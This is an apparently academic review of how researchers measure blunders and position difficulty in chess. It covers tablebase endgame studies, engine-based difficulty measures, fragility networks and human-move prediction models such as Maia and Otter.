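Before the reanalysis, Gobet (2003), in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, objected that the engine in the original study picked up only gross tactical mistakes, whereas top players lose more games through small errors that add up. He also pointed out that the statistical test wrongly treated moves as independent. Grandmasters might also play more cautiously when they can't see the board. They could then make as many errors as in rapid games while facing easier decisions, and a simple error count would miss the harm.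 A baseline like Regan and Haworth's could help test this, because it adjusts for the options available in each position.

Gobet disagreed with Chabris and Hearst mainly about how to interpret the 36% rise in errors from classical to rapid games. They called the rise substantial and took it as evidence that calculating ahead matters. Gobet thought it was small for such a large cut in thinking time, and therefore consistent with grandmasters relying mainly on pattern recognition. A better engine could not settle this, because neither theory predicted how large the rise should be.

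### Equal evaluations, unequal results

A stable engine evaluation can still be a poor guide to how games between people turn out. The clearest evidence is Park's set of 1,661 opening positions. Park ran Stockfish 18 on candidate positions to depths of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28. A position qualified if the final evaluation was within 10 centipawns of zero and the last three evaluations were within 50 centipawns of one another.

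For each game, Park subtracted White's expected score, based on the players' ratings, from White's actual score, then averaged the differences for each position. White did better than expected in some positions and Black in others. The median size of the average difference was about 0.018 of a point per game.

Park measured each imbalance in two separate groups of accounts and compared each position only with others from the same opening family, because White scores better in some openings than in others. The slope for predicting the second group's imbalances from the first's was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). If White did four percentage points better than the family average in the first group, the expected advantage in the second was about 2.8 points. Random measurement error lowers the slope, and correcting for it gives about 1.05.

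The pattern held up in further tests. When Park searched to depth 36, 267 positions moved outside the 10-centipawn range, but the slope for the rest was still 0.67. A different engine, lc0, also evaluated all but one of the positions as close to equal. The imbalances from October 2025 also predicted those from June 2026, with a slope of 0.90.

Stockfish's assessment that all these positions are draws with perfect play may be correct. If so, even a tablebase that covered the opening would not explain the imbalances. The results also do not rule out home preparation as part of the cause.

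This matters for small losses. Within the 10-centipawn range, each extra centipawn for White was associated with a gain of only about 0.0005 of a point in White's results. At that rate, the typical imbalance of 0.018 is worth about 34 centipawns (margin of error roughly 23 to 62). A player who gives up 15 centipawns to reach a position that people handle well may have made a good practical choice, so a loss of this size is weak evidence of a mistake, at least in the opening of fast online games. A loss of several pawns in a level position is much stronger evidence, because few imbalances are large enough to offset it.

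### Checks on a study that uses engine labels

A study should give the engine's exact version, the search depth, the number of moves evaluated, and how the researchers obtained the value of the move played, so that others can reproduce the labels. Park confirmed that the Stockfish file matched the official release, and a second run gave identical evaluations at every depth the two runs shared.

Researchers should relabel a random sample of decisions with a deeper search and a different engine, and report how many labels change in each group they compare. Suppose people err on 5% of moves in both calm and complicated positions, but the engine wrongly labels 0.5% of good moves as errors in calm positions and 2% in complicated ones. The measured error rates would be about 5.5% and 6.9%, so complicated positions would seem to cause about a quarter more errors, and a larger sample would make this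 false difference look more certain.

Tablebases provide a more direct test for endings. A researcher can switch off the engine's access to them, run the engine on solved positions with the settings used in the study, and count how often it marks a move as an error when the move doesn't change the minimax value. The result won't necessarily apply to the middle game, but a high rate of false errors in endings would be a good reason to distrust the settings.

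A study that uses a threshold to label errors should report results at several thresholds, preferably with each one converted into expected score for the players studied. A difference that appears at 150 centipawns but disappears at 100 and 200 probably doesn't hold for errors in general. The study should also report error rates per decision and apply the same exclusions to every group. If the groups faced different positions, it should compare each group's losses with those expected from players of the same rating in those positions.

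## Separating difficulty from skill and time in solved endgames

A researcher can use a tablebase to find out which moves were blunders, but not why players made them. In a 2016 study, which they extended in 2017, Anderson and colleagues compared three possible reasons: the player lacked skill, had too little time, or faced a difficult position. Their main conclusion was that the position predicts whether the next move will be a blunder much better than the player's rating or remaining time does.

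They used the 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 elite tournament decisions described earlier, all from endings with up to six pieces. If a position came up more than once in a game, they kept only the first occurrence. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games with three minutes per side so that different time controls would not affect the results. They had no clock times for the tournament games, so their findings about time come only from amateurs.

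### Blunder potential

If *b* of a position's *n* legal moves are blunders, its blunder potential is *b*/*n*, the chance that a randomly chosen move is a blunder. In both sets of games, many positions had only a few possible blunders, and many others had only one sound move.

Players generally blundered more often as *b* rose. In positions with one sound move, they blundered more often when there were more wrong moves to choose from, even though the sound move in such positions is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

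A simple formula describes the pattern fairly well. Suppose a player is *c* times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The blunder rate is then

*b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*).

The best fit was *c* ≈ 15 for the amateurs and *c* ≈ 100 for the elite players. For the earlier king-and-pawn ending, where two of Black's three moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder probability of 2/(15 + 2), or about 12%, for amateurs and 2/(100 + 2), or about 2%, for elite players, compared with 67% for a move chosen at random.

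The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The odds of a blunder under random choice are *b*/(*n* − *b*), and a player's actual odds are that number divided by *c*. In the example, the random odds are 2 to 1, so an amateur's are 2 to 15. The table gives the rates for other positions.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (*c* = 15) | Elite players (*c* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
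| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

These rates are averages over positions that may have little else in common. In the king-and-pawn ending, a player who has learned that the black king must step straight back will rarely go wrong, while a player who hasn't may be close to guessing.

### Rating matters less than the position

Higher-rated players blundered less often in both sets of games, although the improvement levelled off among the highest-rated. When Anderson and colleagues grouped positions by blunder potential, skill reduced the blunder rate by about the same proportion in every group.

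Yet the differences between positions were larger than the differences between players. At any given blunder potential, amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.97 points per game. Even elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

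Anderson and colleagues relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute people's performance to their personal qualities when their circumstances matter more. Someone who saw only the two blunder rates might conclude that the 1200-rated players were better at chess.

Some positions recur so often, particularly when mirror images count as the same position, that Anderson and colleagues could also plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. In many positions, stronger players blundered less often, as expected. But in several of the most common ones, skill made little difference, and in several others, stronger players blundered more often.

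They call this last group skill-anomalous. In the examples they give, the player to move has a forced win and cannot lose, so the blunder cannot be a gamble on a better result later in the game. They also checked whether stronger players were moving too fast. The pattern remained when they kept only decisions that took more than 0.735 seconds, the median for the positions they examined, and that left the player at least ten seconds for the rest of the game.

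One possible explanation is that people sometimes get worse at a task before they get better. Children learning English often say "spoke" at first, switch to "speaked" when they learn the rule for past tenses, and return to "spoke" once they learn the exceptions. A chess player might similarly learn a useful rule before learning when it fails. If so, very strong players should do well again in these positions, but the amateur data include too few such players to show this.

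Another possible explanation is the opponent's clock. A player who cannot lose may still win if the opponent runs out of time, so a fast, inaccurate move can be sensible when the opponent has two seconds left. Stronger players may be more aware of this. The check for hurried moves does not rule this out, because it only considers how much time the player choosing the move has left. A researcher could repeat the comparison using only games in which the opponent also had plenty of time.

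### Ten seconds left

The amateurs' blunder rate changed little until they had about ten seconds left for the rest of the game, then rose sharply. With ten seconds left, the rate ranged from about 5% for the strongest amateurs to 7.5% for the weakest. As the time approached zero, it rose to about 11% for everyone. Skill therefore helped least under the most severe time pressure, perhaps because players had no time to use it.

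The difficulty of the position again mattered more than the time left. Players rated between 1500 and 1599 blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than they did with over a minute left in positions where the blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Difficulty could outweigh even a large advantage in both skill and time. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left did better at a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left did at 0.8.

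Players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on. Among players with at least 20 seconds left, about 4% of nearly instant moves were blunders, compared with more than 8% of moves that took over three seconds. Anderson and colleagues suggest that players think longer when they are unsure, and that the extra time does not fully make up for the harder decision. They doubt that the extra thought itself does any harm.

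### Predicting individual blunders

To compare the three factors directly, Anderson and colleagues trained programs to predict whether a player would blunder. They took 6.6 million decisions from the 320,000 most common amateur positions and discarded most of the sound moves. This left 600,000 decisions, half of them blunders, so random guessing would be right half the time. They used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and got almost identical results from logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

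Besides *b* and *n*, the programs received a measure of how easily the opponent could go wrong next. In the king-and-pawn ending, either of Black's blunders leaves White with eight legal moves, only two of which keep the win, so White's blunder potential is 6/8, or 0.75. A mistake this hard to punish may also be hard for Black to recognise.

| Information used | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|
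| None (random guessing) | 0.50 |
| Time left | 0.53 |
| Both players' ratings | 0.55 |
| Blunder potential | 0.73 |
| All measures of difficulty | 0.75 |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 0.75 |

Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve accuracy. For the elite players, accuracy was 0.77 using difficulty alone, and adding ratings and time again did not improve it.

Anderson and colleagues then gave chess players a similar task in an online quiz. Each question showed two positions with the ratings and clock times, and the participant had to pick the position in which White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program. The program did better here than in the main test because comparing two positions is easier than judging one alone.

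The program also had the advantage of receiving the number of blunders from a tablebase, whereas the participants had to work out which moves were bad. The result therefore does not show that the program had a better model of how people go wrong. The participants' guesses were harder to predict than the blunders, but blunder potential was the most useful predictor of both.

Among positions with the same *b* and *n*, the opponent's possible mistakes were the most useful information for predicting blunders. Using them alone gave an average accuracy of 0.70, and adding ratings and time raised it only to 0.71. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if blunders were hard to punish, as expected, but when only one move was a blunder, they played it less often if it was hard to punish. Anderson and colleagues had no explanation for this reversal.

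They also predicted blunders separately for each of the 25 positions in which amateurs had made more than 500 blunders. Average accuracy was 0.62 using the player's rating, 0.54 using time, and 0.63 using both. Skill was much more informative here than in the main test. This does not mean that higher-rated players always did better, because each position had its own predictions, and rating could raise accuracy in positions where stronger players erred more as well as in those where they erred less.

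Position, rating and remaining time do not fully account for blunder rates. Anderson and colleagues compared blunder rates in the same position after the opponent's two most common previous moves. The rates differed by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of comparisons, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%. The previous move may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, as in the Einstellung experiments. Or the previous move may indicate how well the players understood the position, if one route to that position follows a good plan and the other a bad one.

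Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, because each previous move had to occur only 50 times. If the true blunder rate is 5% after both moves, two samples of 50 will differ by at least 5 percentage points about a quarter of the time. A 20-point difference would be very unlikely at that rate, but less unlikely in positions where players blunder more often.

### What an accuracy of 0.55 means

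In the original data, a program that always predicted a sound move would be right more than 95% of the time. Balancing the data prevents such a useless strategy from looking successful, but it makes the results harder to relate to real games.

If Anderson and colleagues kept every blunder, the natural blunder rate was about 4.5% (300,000 blunders in 6.6 million decisions). The table uses this rate to convert the accuracies, assuming that each predictor is equally accurate for blunders and sound moves.

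| Predictor | Accuracy on balanced data | Blunder rate when it predicts a blunder | Blunder rate when it predicts a sound move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.75 | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Skill | 0.55 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Time | 0.53 | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Difficulty is still by far the best predictor, but most of the blunders it predicts do not happen. Skill looks more important than its predictive accuracy suggests, because one skill group blunders nearly one and a half times as often as the other.

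Suppose two players make the same number of moves, and one errs on 2% of them and the other on 3%. In data balanced to contain equal numbers of errors and sound moves, the weaker player makes 60% of the errors and about half of the sound moves. Predicting an error whenever the weaker player moves would therefore be about 0.55 accurate, the same as Anderson and colleagues found for ratings.

If errors are independent, a stronger player who makes an error on 2% of moves has a 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, chance of making none in 40 moves. A weaker player who makes an error on 3% of moves has a 0.97⁴⁰, or 30%, chance. Errors are not fully independent in real games, and some moves offer no chance to make one, but a small advantage on each move can still have a large effect on the game.

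The psychologist Robert Abelson made a similar point about baseball in 1985. A player's batting average explains very little of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat, even though it matters over a season. In chess, difficulty changes from move to move and both players face some hard positions, while the stronger player has an advantage throughout. A researcher can therefore find that difficulty best predicts which moves are errors, even though skill best predicts who wins.

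### The range of players and positions

The finding that an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential outweighs 600 rating points is compatible with a large effect of skill. According to the formula, raising the blunder potential from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the odds of a blunder by 2.25, and other increases of 0.2 multiply them by more. If the formula holds at each rating, players rated 1800 could blunder half as often as players rated 1200 without contradicting the finding.

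The result also depends on how much skill and difficulty vary in the sample. The comparison covered only amateurs rated from 1200 to 1800, but its positions ranged from nearly safe to ones where almost every move was a blunder. Skill would be a better predictor if the sample included beginners and grandmasters, and difficulty would be a worse one if all the positions were similarly dangerous. Ratings were more accurate predictors in the 25 fixed positions, which fits this reasoning, although those positions were also unusual in having produced so many blunders.

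The difference between the amateur and elite curves roughly indicates the effect of a wider range. Amateurs have about a 6% chance of blundering when half the legal moves are blunders, while elite players reach that rate only when about 87% are. At that blunder rate, the groups therefore differ by about 0.37 in blunder potential. This difference cannot be attributed to skill alone, because the amateurs played three-minute games and the elite players played in tournaments.

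Fast games may also make skill look less important among the amateurs. Their blunder rates converged as time ran out, so the more decisions a study includes from the last few seconds, the less rating will appear to matter. The effect of time was concentrated in the last ten seconds, so time could predict blunders poorly overall and still have a large effect on a few decisions. The games also used a single time control in which nobody started with more than three minutes. This limited the range of times studied, and the data cannot show how much players would gain from an hour.

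### Using the answers to measure difficulty

To calculate blunder potential, a researcher must know which legal moves are mistakes. This gives difficulty an advantage in predicting errors over rating and time, which are known without the tablebase. Blunder potential would predict errors even among players who chose moves at random and found every position equally confusing.

The formula suggests that much of blunder potential's predictive power comes from measuring how many ways there are to go wrong, not how hard those mistakes are to recognise. With a constant *c*, people's odds of blundering are the same fraction of a randomly chosen move's odds in both safe and dangerous positions. Blunder potential is useful for predicting errors, but it is narrower than difficulty in the ordinary sense.

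McIlroy-Young and colleagues predicted errors throughout the game, including in positions that have not been solved. They defined an error as a move that reduced the player's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by at least 10 percentage points. Their test data were also half errors and half other moves. Given only the board, the three types of program they tried were right 56.4%, 62.9% and 67.7% of the time. All three had the same information, so how much difficulty appeared to matter depended on how well the program could infer difficulty from the position.

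When the researchers added information including the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's evaluation of the position, the three accuracies rose to 63.0%, 66.0% and 71.7%. In the endgame study, information beyond the board had not improved the predictions. The gain can't be credited to skill and time alone, because the engine's evaluation partly describes the position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also excluded the fastest games and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, where time is likely to matter most. The positions and the definition of error differ too, so comparing the two studies does not directly measure how much the answer key helped.

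### A larger study of won endgames

The economists Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, tested part of the result on Lichess games. They analysed 227 million decisions by about 237,000 players in positions with six or fewer pieces. Each position had at least one winning move and at least one move that gave up the win. They excluded the first thousand endgame moves each player made from winning positions, so that inexperience would not explain the errors. They also gave every player equal weight.

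On average, about 15 of the 21 legal moves kept the win, and a player choosing at random would have given it up about a quarter of the time. The actual players did so 6% of the time. They won 31% of the games in which they had just made such a mistake, compared with 74% after a move that kept the win.

Salant and Spenkuch confirmed that players err more often when a smaller share of the available moves is winning. They also tested whether having more options makes a choice harder in itself, as some psychologists have argued. Once they accounted for the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves, the number of available moves had practically no effect. This supports using the ratio *b*/*n* rather than the number of options to measure difficulty.

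However, blunder potential counts drawing and losing moves equally, since either gives up the win. When a drawing move replaced a losing one among the available moves, the error rate rose by an average of 0.84 percentage points, or about 14% of its usual level. Players presumably find it harder to distinguish a win from a draw than from a loss.

The study also included a wider range of skill and time controls. Players with official titles erred about 0.8 percentage points less often than untitled players in comparable positions, and grandmasters about 1.1 points less often. Titled and untitled players differed little in easily won positions. The gap appeared mainly when the quickest forced checkmate was at least 30 half-moves away, and it widened in slower games. Skill and time therefore seem to reinforce each other, which fits the convergence of the amateurs' blunder rates in the last seconds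 of three-minute games.

These estimates still come mostly from fast play. The median player had 22 seconds left and spent one second on the move. The untitled players were also experienced, which narrows the skill gap between them and titled players. Salant and Spenkuch did not repeat the comparison of how well difficulty, skill and time predict errors, so they confirmed that blunder potential has an effect but not how much more it matters than skill or time.

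Salant and Spenkuch (2024) found evidence that a position's difficulty depends on more than the number of wrong moves. For the revised version of their study, *Complexity and Satisficing*, they recruited 3,966 online players. Each player saw up to 25 endgame positions with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether the move was winning, drawing or losing. The three answers were equally likely to be correct, so a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

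Players made more errors when the forced checkmate was further away and when the opponent had more possible replies. They judged only one move, so they could not have erred more just because more of the available moves were bad. Like blunder potential, the distance to checkmate has to be looked up in a tablebase and is unavailable for most of the game.

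## Measuring difficulty in positions that are not solved

Most positions are not in any tablebase, so a researcher has to estimate their difficulty from the board, from an engine's search, or from how people have played. It helps to separate how likely a player is to make a wrong move from how much that move worsens the player's position. Several of the available measures combine the two.

### Counting moves and comparing evaluations

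The number of legal moves is the easiest measure to compute, but in solved endings it had practically no effect on errors after accounting for the mix of winning, drawing and losing moves. It can also vary too little to be useful. Marc Barthelemy's *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* examines Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements. Each position led to about 20 new ones regardless of the starting arrangement, while a measure based on engine evaluations varied more than sixfold across the same arrangements.

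That measure uses the evaluation gap, Δ, between the best and second-best moves. Barthelemy assumes that a player choosing between those two moves finds the better one with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably perceive. The information cost of the decision is −log₂ *P*, measured in bits. Barthelemy adds up these costs over the first ten moves by each side. The paper sometimes calls the total an entropy, but also points out that it is not the entropy of a probability distribution.

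The table uses Δ₀ = 10 centipawns, Barthelemy's value for experts. The last column multiplies the gap by the chance of choosing the worse move.

| Gap (centipawns) | Chance of finding the better move | Information cost (bits) | Average loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The information cost is highest when the two moves are equally good and choosing either does no harm. Under the same formula, the average loss peaks when the moves differ by about 13 centipawns. A study of errors should therefore not use the information cost as a predicted error rate.

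A more serious problem is that the formula rates every position with a large gap as easy. In de Groot's position A, one capture wins by force, so the gap is probably large, yet most of the weaker players never considered the capture. A routine recapture can have the same gap. In an earlier paper, *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023), Barthelemy interpreted a large gap as a tipping point, where the choice of move largely decides the game. That interpretation is safer, because the gap measures how much better the top move is than the second and is only weak evidence of how hard the top move is to find. The gap also ignores all the other moves, so it is zero whether two moves are equally good and thirty lose or all thirty-two are equally good.

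### How far an engine has to look

Another approach is to measure how much computation an engine needs to analyze a position. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, recorded how many seconds Stockfish 8 took to reach a depth of 21 (3.87 seconds for one example position). This time depends on the computer, so the number of positions searched is easier to reproduce, and they report similar results with it.

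The number of continuations an engine searches depends on the position and on how soon the engine tries the good moves, because engines drop inferior lines early. The number can also be high when a person would find the game easy. For example, a player who is a queen ahead on an open board may have dozens of safe ways to win despite the huge number of continuations to search.

A researcher can instead record the depth at which the engine first chooses the best move, or the depth at which it settles on that move. Suppose an engine chooses a capture at depths 1 to 4, a retreat at depths 5 to 11, and the capture again from depth 12 onwards. The settling depth, 12, is usually more informative than the first depth, 1, because a player who looks a little way ahead will see a reason to reject the capture, and only one who looks further will see why it works. A player who captures at once may have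 chosen the right move without seeing any reason to reject it.

*Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about research with Tamal Biswas, uses data from Stockfish 6 and Komodo 9 to connect search depth with human error and satisficing (settling for a move that seems good enough). Guid and Bratko's complexity score also relied on changes in an engine's first choice as it searched deeper.

People do not search one layer at a time, so a deeper solution is not always harder for them to find. Players who know the pattern can immediately see the smothered mate in the Einstellung experiments, although it takes five moves (nine half-moves). The same players may never think of a quiet defensive move that is only three half-moves deep.

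The settling depth also depends on where the researcher stops the search. In the Chess960 study, the highest evaluation of any starting position was 5.89 pawns at depth 10 but 0.81 at depth 30. None of the top three positions at depth 10 were still in the top three at depth 20. A move that seems to have settled by depth 15 may be replaced at depth 25, so a researcher should repeat the measurement with a deeper search on at least a sample of positions.

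### Fragility

Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, proposed a measure that needs no engine. It represents a position as a network, with an arrow from each piece to every piece it attacks or defends. A piece's betweenness, *g*, is high if many of the shortest routes between other pieces run through it:

*g*(*p*) = [1 / ((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2))] × Σ σ_st(*p*)/σ_st,

where *n* is the number of pieces, σ_st is the number of shortest routes from piece *s* to piece *t*, and σ_st(*p*) is the number of those that pass through *p*. The position's fragility is the sum of *g* over all the pieces under attack.

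Suppose there are six pieces on the board, and the only connections are that a white bishop defends a white knight, a black queen attacks the knight, and the knight attacks a black pawn. Two routes run through the knight, from the bishop to the pawn and from the queen to the pawn, so the knight's betweenness is 2/(5 × 4), or 0.1. Because the knight is under attack, the position's fragility is also 0.1. The pawn is under attack too but adds nothing, since it doesn't attack or defend anything and so no route runs through it. The same would be true of a rook in its place if the rook didn't attack or defend anything.

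In 20,685 games, mostly by leading players, fragility typically peaked around move 16. Barthelemy also compared the peaks with celebrated moves in games from a Chess.com list of the best ever played. According to the published list, the peak came within three half-moves of a celebrated move in five of nine games. In Nigel Short's 1991 win against Jan Timman, it came 28 half-moves before the celebrated move.

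Stockfish's evaluations were mostly close to zero before the peak in fragility and often large afterwards, which Barthelemy interprets as evidence of a turning point. But games generally begin level and end with someone winning, so splitting them at almost any point around move 16 would show a similar change. A better test would compare each peak with a randomly chosen move from the same stage of another game. Nobody appears to have tested whether people err more in fragile positions. If they do, the measure would be useful because it does not rely on the engine that labels the errors.

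### One hard option or a hard set of options

A position can be difficult because one move is hard to judge or because the available moves make a poor set to choose from. Salant and Spenkuch call the first object complexity and the second composition complexity. In their model, a player sees the value of a move with random error. The standard deviation of that error is the move's complexity minus the player's skill, or zero if skill is larger. The player examines moves in random order and accepts the first one that seems good enough.

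For example, suppose a winning move is worth 1, a drawing move 0 and a losing move −1. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution and the player accepts any move that seems worth more than 0.5.

| Move examined | Chance of accepting it, standard deviation 0.5 | Chance of accepting it, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 84% | 69% |
| Drawing | 16% | 31% |
| Losing | 0.1% | 7% |

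When a move is harder to judge, players are more likely to reject it if it is winning and to accept it if it is bad. Drawing moves are more tempting than losing ones because a draw is closer in value to a win.

Salant and Spenkuch tested these predictions on their 227 million endgame decisions, measuring a move's complexity by its distance from forced checkmate. They compared decisions that had the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves, and in which the other winning and losing moves were the same distances from checkmate. They also adjusted for differences between players. When a winning move was two half-moves further from checkmate, players chose it 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points less often, a relative fall of 10% to 24%.

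Players made mistakes about 3% of the time when the quickest checkmate was at most fifteen half-moves away, and more than 20% of the time when it was over sixty away. With the mix of moves held fixed, the error rate hardly changed up to about twenty half-moves and then rose steeply.

The error rate also depended on the composition of the set. Adding a drawing move raised it by 0.81 points and adding a losing move by 0.25, while adding another winning move lowered it by 0.28. These estimates come from the working paper. The accepted version of the study keeps the analysis of single moves but drops the tests of composition.

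Players might choose quicker wins because they prefer them, even if longer wins are no harder to recognise. To check this, Salant and Spenkuch looked at positions where every winning move was at least fifty half-moves from checkmate, and separately compared moves at the same distance that left the opponent different numbers of replies. The pattern remained in these checks. Their experiment provides stronger evidence because people only had to judge a highlighted move, so preferring a quick win could not affect the answer. Each extra half-move to checkmate raised the rate of wrong judgments by 0.62 points, or by 1.07 points when they compared moves by the same piece in the same position.

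Salant and Spenkuch also tested whether players settle for the first good move they consider. If players compare several moves and pick the one that looks best, making one winning move harder to judge should draw choices away from the other winning moves, because a noisier impression is more often too favourable. If players stop at the first satisfactory move, they should choose the other winning moves more often. Salant and Spenkuch rejected the comparison account for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions each. The order in which moves come to mind therefore matters, and none of the measures computed from the board or an engine includes it.

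For unsolved positions, a researcher can use an engine to estimate both kinds of complexity. The share of legal moves that worsen the evaluation by more than a stated amount estimates the complexity of the set of moves, and the search depth at which a move's evaluation settles estimates the complexity of that move. Both estimates are subject to the engine's weaknesses.

### Learning difficulty from human choices

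Puzzle ratings come directly from people's successes and failures. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. If the person fails, the puzzle's rating rises and the person's falls. Someone rated 1600 has about a 24% chance of solving a puzzle rated 1800, using the Elo formula as an approximation.

Puzzle ratings capture whatever makes a puzzle hard for people, including things no one has thought to measure. But solvers know there is something to find, whereas players in a game often err because they don't realise the moment is critical. A solver usually has to find several moves in a row, so the rating reflects the difficulty of the whole sequence rather than of one decision. Most puzzles also have a single clearly best answer, so they are not representative of ordinary positions.

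Models that predict human moves can estimate the difficulty of positions that nobody has reached. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine versions of one such model, Maia, each on the games of players in a different 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. If the 1100 version gives the only sound move a 20% probability and the 1900 version gives it 70%, the position is probably much easier for stronger players.

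The researchers also trained separate programs to predict serious mistakes directly, but this required many moves that Stockfish had already labelled. A move predictor needs no such labels for training, and a researcher can apply any definition of error to its predictions afterwards.

Maia-2 (Tang et al., 2024) replaced the separate versions of Maia with one model that takes both players' ratings as inputs, which makes it easier to compare predictions across skill levels. Carlson's Matilda focuses on much stronger players, and Narayanan and colleagues' model also predicts results.

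*Otter* added the last 20 moves and the clock as inputs. Its developer trained it on 117 million rapid games from 2024 and tested it on 1.1 million positions from February 2025, divided equally among 11 rating bands.

| Model | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Otter, position and ratings only | 47.6% |
| Otter with the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| Otter with the last 20 moves and the clock | 55.2% |
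| Maia-2, on its own test positions | 53.3% |

The previous moves clearly help, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. Without them, Otter did worse than Maia-2, so some of the gain may make up for a weaker analysis of the board. With these inputs, the model's prediction describes a position reached in a particular way with a particular amount of time left. To estimate the difficulty of the position alone, a researcher should fix the rating and the clock and average the predictions over the usual ways of reaching it.

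Otter correctly predicted 62.5% of moves after the 80th half-move and 55.8% of moves in the middle game. A high rate of correct predictions does not mean that positions are easy, because a move can be predictable when most people make the same mistake.

### Why human-move models miss blunders

*Otter* also reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders. The paper's explanation is that the model learns the most common move at each rating, and blunders are too rare to influence training much. The paper says all earlier human-move models share this limitation, but gives no figures for its size.

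Part of the problem comes from looking only at the model's first choice. Suppose that 100 people face a position. Fifty-five play one sound move, 15 play another, and the remaining 30 are split evenly among six blunders. The first choice of a perfect model is the most popular sound move, so it never predicts a blunder. But the model also gives each blunder a probability of 5%, and adding these gives the correct error rate of 30%. For any position, the predicted error rate is

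Σ *p_i*, added over the moves that count as errors,

where *p_i* is the probability of move *i*. Weighting each probability by the loss from that move gives the expected loss.

The probabilities may still be too low. Otter's training penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the move the person played. On average, this penalty is smallest when the probabilities match what people do, including their rare mistakes. But underestimating a rare mistake raises the penalty only slightly. If people blunder 4% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the average penalty rises by only about 0.008, whereas predicting 25% for something that happens half the time raises it by 0.144.

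A researcher can check a model's predicted error rates by grouping new positions according to those rates. If people err in 16% of the positions where the model predicts 10%, the predictions need correcting. The check should cover each rating band and level of time pressure separately, since a model could be right on average and still predict too few errors for beginners or for players with five seconds left.

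### Comparing players with an engine of similar strength

Zegners and colleagues used a chess engine to estimate how well a player of similar strength should do in each position. They collected 106,391 moves from tournaments between 2014 and 2017, all by players rated at least 2500, and left out each player's first fifteen moves in each game. They evaluated the moves with Stockfish 8 at depth 21, which had an estimated rating of about 3150. For comparison, they had the same program choose a move in every position at depth 12, where it played at roughly 2700, and evaluated those moves at depth 21 too.

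They then compared the two losses. The table shows three possible outcomes when the player's move loses 20 centipawns.

| Loss from the player's move | Loss from the weaker engine's move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | No deviation |
| 20 | 50 | Player did better |
| 20 | 0 | Player did worse |

The same move can therefore count for or against the player, depending on how the weaker engine handled the position. In 60% of cases the losses were equal. *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, called the engine a rational benchmark. The later version calls it a benchmark of "cognitively bounded rationality", which is more accurate because the engine also makes mistakes.

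In positions where the engine needed more time to reach depth 21, players differed from the weaker engine more often. Each extra second raised the chance of doing better than the weaker engine by 0.12 percentage points and the chance of doing worse by 0.15. On this measure, complexity made players' results more variable but barely changed the balance between better and worse. Complex positions may still cause many errors, because the comparison leaves out any error that the player and the weaker engine share.

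The method is therefore useful for finding mistakes peculiar to people, but not for estimating how often people err. A result worse than the engine's may also not be a mistake in practice. Players who were more than half a pawn ahead did worse than the engine 7.9 percentage points more often than players in level positions. Zegners and colleagues suggest that these players may have chosen safer or simpler moves, which could be sensible.

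Two players of equal strength can also have different weaknesses. An engine limited to depth 12 rarely misses a short tactic but may misjudge a plan that takes twenty moves, while many grandmasters are better at judging long plans than at spotting short tactics. The study assumes that players deviate from this engine as often as they would from an ideal benchmark that shared their mental limits. This assumption can't be tested because nobody can observe that benchmark.

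The results were similar for players in other rating ranges and when Komodo 9 replaced Stockfish. In both versions, however, the judge and the weaker engine were the same program at different depths, so the judgements may have been biased towards moves that fit that program's way of evaluating positions. Using Komodo to judge Stockfish's moves, and vice versa, would be a better check.

A model that predicts human moves could also provide the benchmark. Comparing a player's moves with its predictions would show whether the player did better or worse than others with the same rating, but a mistake that nearly everyone makes would look normal.

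### When errors are used to explain themselves

Explaining errors by a position's difficulty is circular if the researcher called the position difficult because people erred there. The statistics can look convincing even when there is no real effect.

Suppose a data set has 1,000 positions with ten decisions in each, and every decision has the same 5% chance of being an error. By chance, about 599 positions will have no errors and 401 will have at least one. A researcher who labels the first group easy and the second hard will find error rates of 0% and about 12.5%. This difference arises only because the same errors were used to label the positions and to calculate the error rates, so another ten decisions from each position would show an error rate of about 5% in both groups.

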